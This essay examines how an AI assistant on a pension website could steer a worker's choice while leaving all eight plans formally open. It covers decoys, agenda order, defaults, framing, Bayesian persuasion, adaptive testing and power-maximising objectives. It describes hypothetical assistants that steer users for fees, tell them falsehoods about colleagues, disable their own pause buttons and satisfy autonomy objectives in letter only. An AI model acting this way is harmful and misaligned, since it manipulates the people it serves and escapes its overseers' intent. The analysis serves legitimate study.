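# Engineered choice: how an AI could keep people formally free to choose and still decide what they choose

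## Why an AI told to protect human choice might still control it

Engineered choice means arranging a decision so that people stay free to take any option but mostly take the one somebody else intended. Shops, employers and governments all do it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned one mild form, which they named nudging, into a tool of public policy, and philosophers still argue about whether nudging leaves people free. The argument now applies to AI too, because some researchers propose that machines should protect or even maximise human autonomy. A machine could do well by such a standard and still decide what people choose.

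Suppose a worker must pick one of eight retirement plans through an AI assistant on her employer's website. The assistant lists the plans, describes them and answers her questions. All eight stay open to her throughout, and nothing happens until she clicks. But the assistant is working to get her to choose one particular plan, its target. In this example, with invented figures, one worker in eight would choose the target from a plain alphabetical list, and nine in ten choose it after a session with the assistant.

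This worker has formal choice because several options are open and her own act determines which one she takes. The order of the plans, their wording and the number shown on the first screen are part of the choice architecture, the features of a situation that affect what people choose. The architect is the person or machine that designs those features, in this case the assistant. Autonomy requires more than formal choice because it means governing one's own life by one's own judgement, and people disagree about what this takes once the options are open. Her choice is self-determined if she, rather than the architect, determines the outcome. It is curated if someone has selected, framed or explained the options so as to make one outcome likely.

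### Most goals make power useful

The fear that AI systems will take control usually starts from instrumental convergence, an argument that Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made prominent. It holds that some things, such as money, information and staying switched on, help with nearly any goal. They are as useful to a system that cures diseases as to one that makes paperclips, so one can predict, without knowing a capable system's goal, that it will pursue them.

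Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by defining an agent's power as the range of outcomes, or more exactly of probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. He considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another, and which must choose between two positions, one of which allows everything the other does and more. The agent is more likely to choose the larger position, because it keeps every option the smaller one offered and, for some of the goals it might have drawn, the extra options include something better. On the pension website, the larger position might be permission to email workers after they log off. An assistant with that permission can leave it unused, so few goals give it a reason to refuse.

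Researchers disagree about how much this predicts. Tarsney himself proves that no such ranking by power covers every pair of positions, and he thinks the result is most informative about agents with a real chance of near-total power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more doubtful. He argues that an agent may not pursue power even if it would help with a goal, because agents care about several things at once. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it. To conclude that agents would disempower humanity, one must also show that they care so little about the consequences that they would accept this outcome to achieve their goals.

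The goal matters, so a designer might try to pick one that rules out takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the general idea that an AI whose final goals correspond to human goals will not disempower humanity, because doing so would conflict with those goals. The conflict is more direct when the goal is autonomy. A system built to cure cancer could seize the world's laboratories and cure cancer afterwards, but a system whose goal is that people govern their own lives could not take over first and achieve its goal later, because the takeover itself would violate that goal.

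Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, come close to formalising this. They propose that an AI maximise a measure of human power, and they list "not disempower humans (by definition)" among its likely behaviours. The corresponding list in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) omits that line.

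### Control that the objective does not register

The self-defeat reply assumes that the agent avoids whatever lowers its score and that taking control lowers the score. The second assumption is plausible for a crude takeover. An assistant that deleted seven of the plans, or enrolled the worker without asking her, would score badly on any reasonable autonomy objective (a goal or constraint meant to make an AI preserve human autonomy). But if the objective only counts open plans and checks that the worker clicked, an assistant can steer workers without losing points, even if it raises the share who choose its target plan from one in eight to nine in ten. This kind of takeover lowers the score only if the objective also penalizes control exercised through the workers' own choices.

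Such control is power in the ordinary sense. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order, even though every topping is still available. This is harmless because they all want the same pizza anyway and have equal power. An assistant whose suggestions workers nearly always follow has the same kind of power over their pensions, but the workers have no comparable power over the assistant.

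Even a careful definition of disempowerment can leave out an AI that steers people's choices. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales says one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what they would not otherwise do. An assistant that steers its users fits this definition well. But discussion of AI takeover focuses mainly on what he calls disenfranchisement, in which humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. In a footnote, he concludes that AI systems that shape civilisation indirectly, through people's preferences and beliefs, have a form of power but do not disenfranchise people, though he thinks this raises similar issues. An objective that penalised only disenfranchisement, as he defines it, would not penalise this steering.

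*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2022) argues roughly that AI systems that do not seek power may still cause a lot of harm, but that the power they already have limits it. For an adviser, that limit could still allow a lot of harm, because its role already lets it influence which of the eight plans the worker chooses. It needs no extra money or computers to steer her, and if one system advises millions of savers, it directs a great deal of capital from its first day.

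An agent that maximises human power can still override a human decision if doing so raises its measure of total human power. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the agent usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help and so of power. If people depend on it heavily enough, it may disable the pause button too.

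### Autonomy as a limit on another goal

A system with an autonomy objective can steer people without wanting control over them. An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on its objective, including actions its designers did not foresee. It has to present the eight plans in some order and wording, and if one presentation leads to a higher score than another, the optimizer picks it.

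Designers can build autonomy into the objective as a constraint. For example, the assistant might maximise the worker's savings at retirement, under the rule that all eight plans stay open and she makes the final choice. Suppose the target plan would leave her with 600,000 dollars and each of the others with 500,000. If she chooses from the alphabetical list, she takes the target one time in eight, and her expected savings are 512,500 dollars. If the assistant steers her, she takes it nine times in ten, and her expected savings are 590,000 dollars. Both presentations satisfy the rule, and the assistant can use any means the rule doesn't forbid, so it steers her.

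In this version the worker at least ends up richer. If the calculation used the fees that a plan pays to the firm running the assistant instead of her savings, it would work the same way, but at her expense. The rule about open plans doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

A stricter rule, which Heitzig and Potham mention but don't pursue, would help somewhat. It says that people's long-term power must not fall below its starting level, though they warn that no course of action may satisfy it. The rule could exclude a plan with ruinous fees, if the fees left the worker able to do less in later life. But it would not stop the assistant from steering her into the 600,000-dollar plan, since more money presumably lets her do more.

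### Autonomy as the quantity to maximise

The trouble may come from the other goal, and an assistant whose only goal was the worker's autonomy might leave the worker alone. One experiment gives this idea some support. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small simulated grid to increase the power of a human stuck behind a locked door, without telling it where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and then move out of the way.

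But doors are an easy case, because opening one takes no decision away from anybody. Heitzig and Potham's measure, one of a family of empowerment measures, gives log₂ *k* bits of power to a person who can reach any one of *k* goals for certain. The eight plans are therefore worth 3 bits. Now suppose that the target is a flexible plan that leaves the worker able, at 67, to take up any of sixteen ways of living (4 bits), while each of the other plans ties her to a fixed pension and leaves her only four (2 bits). An assistant that maximises her power at retirement, on a plain average, would compare

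- the alphabetical list: ⅛ × 4 + ⅞ × 2 = 2.25 bits
- the steered session: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 bits

and steer. By this measure it has given her about a bit and a half of autonomy. It has also made up her mind on whether flexibility is worth more to her than a guaranteed income. Today's 3 bits stay as they were, because they depend on whether she would get plan six if she set out to get plan six, and she would. How she came to want the target makes no difference to the score. A constraint merely permits steering of this kind, whereas a maximised measure of autonomy can reward it.

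Heitzig and Potham's own agent does not make this calculation. It forms no beliefs about what each person wants, so it cannot plan to change those wants. But it can raise its score in other ways, such as changing the length of the menu. People in the model make more mistakes when they have more options. A worker might pick the plan she wants 41 per cent of the time from a list of eight and 62 per cent of the time from a list of four. With the setting Heitzig and Potham favour, the score rises with the number of plans times the square of that chance, which is about 1.3 for the list of eight and 1.5 for the list of four. The assistant therefore shows four, perhaps with the rest behind a link. Because the measure treats all goals alike, any of the seventy possible shortlists is equally good for today's menu, and the assistant can pick one that includes the target.

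Heitzig and Potham write that the agent might also mislead people about one another's behaviour when the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. Suppose the fees of a pooled retirement plan fall only once most of the workforce has joined. If all the workers expect the others to stay out, they all stay out. An assistant that falsely tells the first few that most of their colleagues have already signed up can get the plan going, and everyone retires with more money and more options. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only where measured human power increases. For designers who do object, they suggest adding a penalty on false beliefs to the agent's objective.

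### Satisfying an objective in letter only

An AI satisfies an objective in letter only when it does what the objective literally specifies but not what the designers meant. Machine learning has many examples. Thorstad retells the case of an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a hypothetical system that maximises the number of smiling humans and gets a higher count by filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. The pension assistant's case is less obvious, because all eight plans were open and the worker clicked freely, yet the outcome was close to certain before the worker logged on.

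Thorstad doubts that capable systems will keep failing this way. He told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. If a machine can take instructions in ordinary language and interpret them sensibly, nobody has to reduce autonomy to a formula about open plans.

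That is a reasonable answer to the bucket and tumour examples, where everyone agrees on what the designer meant. Even there, a polite refusal in a chat is weak evidence of what a system will do when its score depends on the result. Autonomy is harder because sensible people disagree about what the instruction means. An assistant told in plain English to respect the worker's autonomy must still decide what order to present the plans in and how favourably to describe each one.

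Writers on freedom disagree about how the AI should treat her choice. Under Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism, it may steer her towards her own good as long as it removes no plan and she can easily turn down the one it favours. Those who measure autonomy by what a person is able to do would have it preserve a wide range of things she can do. Others accept influence only if it passes through her own reasoning, as evidence about fees does and a pre-ticked box does not. Theorists of domination ask who has the power to steer her, even if they never use it, and who can check that power. Another view is that the choice is hers if she would endorse the way it came about, once she knew. Sceptics argue that no principled line separates helping her to decide from deciding for her.

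## How a choice is steered without closing any option

An architect who may not remove any of the eight plans can still add a ninth, choose the order in which the worker makes her decisions, change how the plans are presented, or control what she learns about them. Shops, committee chairs and lawyers used these methods long before AI assistants existed, and economists and psychologists have explained much of how they work. Most of the methods exploit limited attention or quirks of judgement, but controlling information works even on someone who reasons perfectly.

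### Adding options

Adding an option that hardly anyone chooses can change which of the other options people choose. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices between products such as cars, beers and television sets. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. When students saw only these two, 43 per cent chose the cheaper one. Other students also saw a third beer, which cost $1.80 but had a rating of only 40. Nobody has a reason to buy it, since the first beer is better at the same price. But adding it raised the first beer's share from 43 to 63 per cent.

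The third beer is a decoy, an option that is plainly worse than the target but not plainly worse than the target's rival. Here the rival is the $2.60 beer, which is better than the decoy in quality but costs more. A decoy can also favour the $2.60 beer. When the third beer cost $3.00 and had a rating of 70, the share of the $2.60 beer rose from 57 to 75 per cent. So an architect can make either of the same two beers the clear favourite by choosing which decoy to add.

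Most models of choice rule this out because they assume regularity, which means that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular. Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons why decoys break this rule, without settling on one. The decoy rated 40 stretches the range of quality from 20 points to 30, so the target's shortfall of 20 points may look less serious. The decoy also gives people an easy comparison. Seeing that the target beats it takes less effort than weighing price against quality, so people who want to save effort may just choose the target. The stretched range can't be the full explanation, because decoys that stretched it further had no larger effect.

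Decoys do not always work, though. They raised the target's share in 18 of 24 comparisons, by about 9 points on average. One decoy, a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 40, lowered the cheap beer's share to 35 per cent, perhaps because people are slower to notice that an option is worse when both numbers differ. Huber and colleagues also expected a worse option to be harder to notice when there are more options or attributes. That should protect a worker who faces eight plans with a page of terms each, unless the assistant makes the worse plan easy to notice. It can put the target on the first screen beside a plan with the same terms and a higher fee, and leave the other six further down.

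Adding a near-duplicate of a rival option works differently, by splitting the rival's supporters. Huber and colleagues describe a common view among researchers, the similarity hypothesis, that a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. Suppose that 40 per cent of workers would pick the target and 60 per cent a rival index fund. If the assistant adds a second, almost identical index fund and the two split their supporters evenly, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The target is now the most popular plan, although nobody has moved to it. The assistant can truthfully tell the next workers that it is the most popular, and some will choose it for that reason.

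Copying the target can help instead if workers pick more or less at random. A worker who picks blindly between the target and one rival takes the target half the time. If there are three versions of the target, she takes one of the three 75% of the time, which benefits a firm that earns the same fee from each. But if workers choose carefully, the three versions mostly divide the workers who would have picked the target anyway. An architect therefore needs to know how people are choosing before deciding what to copy.

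### Settling things in a chosen order

A large flying club had to decide which aircraft to own. Its members disagreed strongly, were still discussing hundreds of possible fleets, and were to settle the matter by majority vote at a single meeting. Two members, Charles Plott and Michael Levine, had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not yet know how wide the range of such circumstances was.

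An example with three voters and three fleets shows how. The first voter ranks the fleets A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A chair who wants C holds the vote between A and B first. A wins, and then loses to C. A chair who wants A starts with B against C, and one who wants B starts with C against A. All three fleets are put to a vote and everyone votes sincerely, but the fleet the chair brings in last wins.

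One person with a consistent ranking can't produce a cycle like this. If the worker compared whole plans two at a time, she would end up with her favourite whatever the order. But people often narrow a long list one feature at a time, and John Hauser argues in *Agendas and Consumer Choice* that the order in which customers select or eliminate options may affect individual choices as well.

Suppose the eight plans come in four types, each from two managers between whom the worker is indifferent. She wants some risk but not too much, and if she thought about each type she would score them out of ten like this:

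| | Guaranteed income | Flexible withdrawals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Bonds | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | |

The assistant asks her one question at a time, and she picks the answer whose plans she would score higher on average. If it asks about investments first, she chooses shares (7 against 4) and then guaranteed income (9 against 5), and gets her favourite plan. If it asks about withdrawals first, she chooses flexible withdrawals (6 against 5) and then bonds (7 against 5). Both answers are sensible, but she ends up with a plan she would score 7, even though the one she would score 9 was on the website throughout, behind a link to the full list.

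She could defeat this if she knew the question about shares was coming, because she would then ask for guaranteed income first. Members of a committee can also defeat a chair if they talk to one another and plan their votes. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) cautions that the agenda's power was clear in experiments where members could barely communicate, and that nobody had yet established how far it extended beyond them. A worker alone with an assistant is closer to those experiments than to a real committee, since she has nobody else to consult and the assistant knows which question comes next.

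Making the order irrelevant might not solve the problem either. *No Way Out* (2025) examines when committees that set policy over many periods will reach the same decisions whatever the agenda. Under the conditions that earlier work had identified as making the agenda harmless, an interest group can get its preferred policy adopted more often by influencing the committee in as little as one period. This suggests that a neutral order does not prove that nobody is steering the choice, though the theorem concerns committees and may not apply to one person choosing a pension.

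### Presenting the same plans differently

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. On the pension website, it would be a box already ticked when the page loads. Defaults matter a great deal for pensions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites a well-known American case in which participation among new employees rose from 49 to 86 per cent when employers enrolled them automatically.

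Part of the reason is that comparing plans takes effort. Suppose the worker thinks that comparing the other seven plans would take an evening and gain her about 200 dollars. She would rather have the evening, so she leaves the box ticked. This isn't irrational, but she would also have left it ticked next to several other plans. In effect, the architect can choose for her among all the plans she thinks are within 200 dollars of the best.

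She may also take the ticked box as advice. Following it is a good policy if her employer ticked it after asking a pensions expert what suits most staff. But if the assistant ticked it because of the fees, she is mistaken in thinking that anyone recommended the option for her benefit.

The ticked plan also becomes a reference point, the position from which she counts gains and losses. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and for simplicity this example counts losses double. Plan A costs 100 dollars a year less in fees than plan B, but plan B pays 150 dollars a year more, so B is 50 dollars a year better. If A is ticked, moving to B means gaining 150 dollars and losing 100, which feels like losing 200, so she stays with A. If B is ticked, moving to A means gaining 100 dollars and losing 150, which feels like losing 300, so she stays with B.

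The order of plans on the page can steer a choice because people's attention is limited. A worker who reads from the top and stops at the first plan that seems good enough never sees the ones below it. If three of the eight plans would satisfy her, the architect decides which of the three she gets by placing it above the other two. This fails with someone who reads the whole list, so an architect who relies on it has a reason to make the descriptions long.

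Wording can move the reference point even when there is no default. In the best-known example, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people, 72 per cent preferred the certain programme. When the same programmes are described by deaths, 400 people will die under the first, while the second carries a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. Most people then prefer the gamble. Both programmes save 200 lives on average, but the word "saved" tends to make people see gains compared with 600 deaths, while "die" tends to make them see losses compared with no deaths. People tend to avoid risk when they are thinking about gains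 and to accept it when they are trying to escape a loss. Tversky and Kahneman also found such reversals in choices about money, including real money.

The assistant can do the same with pensions. Suppose one plan leaves the worker with $500,000 for certain, and another leaves her with either $400,000 or $600,000, with equal chances. To sell the certain plan, the assistant measures from $400,000 and tells her that the certain plan is sure to add $100,000, while the risky one has an even chance of adding nothing. To sell the risky plan, it measures from $600,000 and tells her that the certain plan is sure to fall $100,000 short, while the risky one has an even chance of no shortfall. Both descriptions are accurate. The assistant can't avoid this by giving only the totals, because the worker will probably compare them with something anyway, such as her current savings or what a colleague has.

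### Deciding what she finds out

A careful worker could resist most of this by ignoring decoys, reading all eight plans and redoing the sums in her own terms. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that such care would not be enough if somebody else designed the evidence.

In their example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She wants only to reach the correct verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Before any investigation, she and the prosecutor both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation by deciding whom to call, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes's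 rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions than in either case with an investigation that is only partly informative.

Let it have two possible results, *g*, which points to guilt, and *i*, which points to innocence. A guilty defendant should always produce *g*, because any guilty defendant who produced *i* would be a conviction thrown away. The remaining question is how often an innocent defendant should produce *g*. Call that probability *x*. When the judge sees *g*, Bayes's rule gives

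- probability of guilt after *g* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

The prosecutor wants *x* as large as possible, because each innocent defendant who produces *g* is another conviction, but the judge convicts only if this probability is at least 0.5. That requires 0.7*x* to be no more than 0.3, so the best *x* is 3/7. The overall chance of *g*, and so of a conviction, is

- 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

In a hundred such trials there are 30 guilty defendants and 70 innocent ones. All 30 of the guilty produce *g*, and so do 30 of the innocent. The judge convicts these 60, knowing that half of them are innocent, and acquits the other 40, all of whom are innocent. (At exactly even odds she could just as well acquit. If that worried the prosecutor, he could make *x* very slightly smaller and get almost the same result.)

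No investigation could make the judge convict more than 60% of the time. Her beliefs in guilt must average 0.3 over all the possible results, because a rational person can't expect evidence to move her in a particular direction. She convicts only when her belief is at least 0.5, so she can convict at most 0.3/0.5 of the time. Rationality imposes no other constraint, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that any pattern of beliefs with that average can be produced by some investigation.

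The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70 trials out of 100 (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had skipped it and acquitted everyone. But when she sees *g*, she has no better option than to convict. Nobody has lied to her or exploited a bias. Philosophers disagree about whether selecting true information in this way counts as manipulation.

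The pension assistant can copy this design. Suppose the target suits 30 per cent of workers, and a worker will take it only if there is at least an even chance that it suits her. The assistant offers a short suitability test. Every worker whom the target suits gets the result "good match", and so do three in seven of the rest. The test can produce these results without any randomness. It might include questions about age and attitude to risk but none about plans to change jobs, which make the target unsuitable for many people. Sixty per cent of workers then take the target, and they would do so even if they had read beforehand exactly how the test works.

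This depends on two features of the situation, either of which could be absent. The first is that the choice is all or nothing. The assistant gains because a worker who sees a 49 per cent chance that the plan suits her refuses it, while a worker who sees a 50 per cent chance takes it. If she instead divided her contributions, and put into the target a share equal to her probability that it suits her, the average share would be 30 per cent whatever the test, because her beliefs average out to 30 per cent.

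The judge's reasoning also depends on the prosecutor being unable to alter or hide what he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow can relax this condition somewhat. The outcome is the same if the prosecutor can withhold results but not fake them, and the judge knows which investigation he ran. A sender who can fake results does worse. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* illustrates this with a central bank whose reports become less persuasive as its credibility falls. A regulator who certified that the pension website's assistant never misreports a test result would protect workers from lies, but would also make the test more effective at steering them.

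### What an optimizer adds

Software can give each person a different version of a website and change it while she uses it, whereas a human designer usually builds one version for everybody and revises it occasionally. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for steering that draws on data about a person and keeps adjusting as she responds. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Susser wrote about much the same thing under the name "adaptive choice architectures".

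An assistant that knows the individual can steer more people, as the suitability test shows. Suppose the target suits a quarter of one group of workers and 40 per cent of another group of the same size, and the workers know these figures. The test above, which passes three in seven of the unsuited, fails completely with the first group, because a worker there who hears "good match" puts the chance that the target suits her at only 44 per cent and turns it down. If the assistant can't tell the groups apart, its best test passes one in three of the unsuited, and half of the first group and 60 per cent of the second take the target, or 55 per cent overall. If it can tell them apart, it gives each group its own test, and 50 per cent of the first and 80 per cent of the second take the target, or 65 per cent overall. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a related case, in which the judge knows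 how common guilt is and the prosecutor doesn't, and works out which investigations work best when the prosecutor must guard against the worst case.

Continually adjusting to a person's choices also helps to steer them. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, simulated a learner that chose between two buttons a hundred times. Each button had to carry a reward in exactly 25 rounds, so neither was better overall. The designer decided only which rounds those were, and aimed to get the learner to press the first button as often as possible. Placing the first button's rewards early and the second's late, on the rule of thumb that first impressions count, got the first button 55 per cent of the presses. A computer search that used a mathematical model of how the learner learns found a schedule that got 64 per cent, and a neural network that chose each reward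 based on the previous presses got 70 per cent.

Those figures make the optimizer look better than it is, because the learner was a program that followed the same model the search used. When Dan and Loewenstein optimized for a different model of learning, the fixed schedule got only 53 per cent and the adaptive one 52, both worse than the rule of thumb. So an optimizer with a wrong model of how a person learns may steer her less well than a designer using a rule of thumb. Dan and Loewenstein announced a competition to compare the methods on human players.

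However, a pension assistant could start without a correct theory of its users, try different wordings, orders and tests on thousands of workers, and keep whatever raised the target's share. This also answers a practical objection to applying Bayesian persuasion to AI. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, a LessWrong forum discussion connecting the model with persuasive AI, one contributor doubts that anyone could list all the possible states of the world the model requires. Frey and Ethayarajh agree that the exact calculation is intractable for free-form text. But a system can learn by trial and error which paragraph sells the plan, without doing that calculation.

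Trial and error can also find combinations that a designer who considers one method at a time would miss. In the earlier example, the target suits 30 per cent of workers. Suppose the box beside it is already ticked and, because switching is a nuisance, workers would now keep the target if there is at least a one-in-three chance that it suits them. The tick alone has no effect, because 30 per cent is still below that threshold. The test alone leads 60 per cent of workers to take the target. With both, the assistant can pass six in seven of the workers whom the target doesn't suit, and 90 per cent of all workers end up with it, although it is wrong for two in three of them.

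An assistant that handles many decisions in a row needs less influence over each one. Three questions with two answers each are enough to pick out one of the eight plans, so a worker who answered at random would reach the target plan one time in eight. If the assistant can raise the chance of the answer it wants from 50 to 80 per cent on each question, she reaches the target about half the time. The assistant can also raise the same choice again every year. Suppose one worker in eight starts with the target plan, and at each annual review the assistant persuades a quarter of the others to switch to it, while nobody switches away. After eight reviews, 91 per cent have it. A worker who says no seven times and then yes has still formally made her own decision each time.

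She might protect herself by sending her own AI agent to read the plans, since it doesn't get tired and can compare all eight. But architects can steer agents too. Frey and Ethayarajh cite experiments in which agents built on language models were more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for people. They also analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They found that after the release of ChatGPT, the text of new listings better predicted whether an AI model would select the product, but became little or no more useful to people. This doesn't establish that agents now select more of what sellers want them to, because the measure also rises when text makes a rejection easier to predict. Sellers also may not have planned the change, since they may have just copied the listings that sold well.

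## The view that choice is respected when no option is removed

On the pension website, libertarian paternalism would let the assistant tick a box, reorder the list or reword the descriptions to steer the worker into a good plan, as long as she could easily choose any of the other seven.

### Why steering can seem harmless

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, introduce the idea with the example of a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. She could choose the order she thinks best for her customers, a random order, or the order that would make them as obese as possible. They doubt that anyone would advocate the second or third. The first is paternalistic, but it coerces nobody, since a customer who wants dessert can walk past the fruit.

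The argument assumes that people choose badly often enough to need help. Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi tested this with employees who had picked their own retirement investments. They showed each employee the range of retirement incomes to expect from three unnamed portfolios: the employee's own, their colleagues' average and their colleagues' median. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

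People may also have no settled preference for an architect to respect. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes a study that asked people what they would pay for safer roads, starting the questions at either 25 or 75 pounds. For the same small cut in the risk of death, the group that started at 25 pounds would pay at most 149 pounds, while the group that started at 75 would pay at least 232. The standard policy may affect drivers' preferences for car insurance in a similar way. New Jersey's standard policy was cheap and gave drivers no right to sue, and about 20 per cent of them paid extra for the full right. Pennsylvania's standard policy included the right, and 75 per cent kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that drivers in the two states want different things. If they are right, what drivers wanted depended on the standard policy,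 so neither state could simply have given them what they wanted.

The right to leave protects people whom the arrangement doesn't suit, and it protects everyone if the planner turns out to be foolish or corrupt. Sunstein and Thaler's favourite example is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees agree to save more each time they get a raise and can drop out whenever they like. At the first company to try it, those who joined raised their saving from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent of their pay in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. Sunstein (2016) reports wide public support for such policies across party lines in *Do People Like Nudges?*, though he accepts that popularity can't settle whether they are ethical.

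### The objective it would give a machine

As an autonomy objective for the pension assistant, the view becomes

- maximise the worker's expected welfare
- provided that all eight plans stay available, and that choosing any of them costs her no more than some small amount of money, time and effort.

The second line doesn't restrict which plan she ends up with. Suppose the assistant can get nine in ten workers into any of the eight plans. Steering them into any one of the eight would satisfy the second line, even the plan with the worst fees, so the measure of welfare is the only basis for choosing among them.

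That gives the measure a great deal of influence. Suppose the designers' formula gives the flexible plan 501 points and the guaranteed income 500. The assistant steers nine in ten workers into the flexible plan. If the designers later give security slightly more weight, and the guaranteed income rises to 502 points, the assistant steers nine in ten into that instead. Every worker is formally free to choose throughout, but a small change to a formula has altered how most of them will live in old age. A cafeteria director who puts the fruit first has far less effect. An optimizer's objective rewards any gain in welfare, however small, and doesn't penalize steering, so nothing in the objective limits how strongly it steers.

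Sunstein lists satellite navigation among his examples of nudges. A driver can ignore the suggested route, but she also tells the device where she wants to go. The designers' formula sets the pension assistant's goal. Thaler and Sunstein say elsewhere that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves, but an assistant still needs some way to find out what people would judge to be better for them.

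Thaler and Sunstein suggest three substitutes for planners who can't measure welfare directly. The planner could pick what most people would choose if asked, make everyone choose, or pick the arrangement from which the fewest people opt out. An AI could easily apply the last rule because opt-outs are easy to count. But a study that Thaler and Sunstein cite shows that this rule can be badly misleading. When employees chose their own investments, fewer than 1 per cent put everything into a money market fund, a low-risk option that usually grows slowly. When the employer made that fund the default, a substantial majority stayed in it. They may have stayed out of inertia rather than satisfaction. An assistant rewarded for few opt-outs could therefore score well by picking plans that people never look at again.

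The limit on how burdensome leaving can be is also hard to set. Sunstein and Thaler say that this burden varies by degrees, with no sharp line between a nudge and a penalty. One arrangement they count as libertarian makes an employee wait a while, and perhaps consult an adviser, before leaving a savings plan. A disinterested human adviser might help her, but on the pension website the adviser would be the assistant, and the consultation would give it another chance to change her mind. If the rule allows leaving to take ten minutes, an assistant that gains from keeping her in the plan will make it take the full ten minutes.

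In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein add a further safeguard, the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It bans a government from choosing any policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. Applied to companies, the principle would rule out some choices that the rule about open plans allows. A firm could tell workers that it ticked the box for a plan because most of them would end up richer, but it could hardly tell them that it did so because the plan pays the firm the highest fees.

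The principle works best when there is a single policy to defend, such as automatic enrolment. An assistant that shows every worker a different page uses thousands of designs, and the firm can defend its general policy of helping people find suitable plans without anyone checking what a particular worker saw. A persuasive assistant might also be good at defending itself. A stricter rule could require the assistant to tell each worker which plan it is steering her towards and why. Experiments would be needed to show how much steering would still work after that disclosure. In theory, the suitability test described earlier would, because it works even on people who know exactly how it was built.

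### Unavoidable influence and avoidable aims

Much of the appeal of libertarian paternalism comes from the claim that steering is unavoidable. If every possible page steers people somewhere, the assistant might as well steer them somewhere good. In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein (2015) argues broadly that nature, the weather and customs all nudge people, so it is pointless to object to nudging in general.

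But Sunstein and Thaler use the word "paternalism" for two different things. They define a paternalistic policy as one that tries to make people better off by influencing their choices. They show only that arrangements unavoidably affect choices. The eight plans must appear in some order, and the order will influence some workers, but nobody has to pick the order because of its influence. Sunstein and Thaler themselves believe that many outcomes in society come from default rules whose effects nobody has seriously thought about, which means those rules influence people without anyone aiming at a result.

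In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, the bioethicist Yashar Saghai (2013) counts only intentional acts as nudges, which excludes unintended influences such as the weather. An essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound goes further and treats the claim of inevitability as itself a framing effect, because people tend to accept the first description of a situation they hear.

An architect who wanted to avoid steering workers toward a particular plan could have a computer shuffle the list separately for each worker. If three plans would satisfy a worker and she takes the first of them she sees, she would have an equal chance of getting each, instead of getting whichever one the architect had put highest. The order would still determine which plan she gets, but nobody would have used it to decide for her.

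Shuffling has drawbacks, especially if the default is also picked at random. Suppose one of the eight plans has ruinous fees, and six workers in ten keep whatever plan the website has ticked. Ticking a plan at random for each worker would leave 7.5 per cent of the workforce in the ruinous one. Shuffling also removes less influence than it seems to. If three of the eight plans are versions of the target, a shuffled list still puts one of them at the top three times in eight. The descriptions can't be randomised in the same way, because somebody has to write them and there is no natural set of alternatives to draw from.

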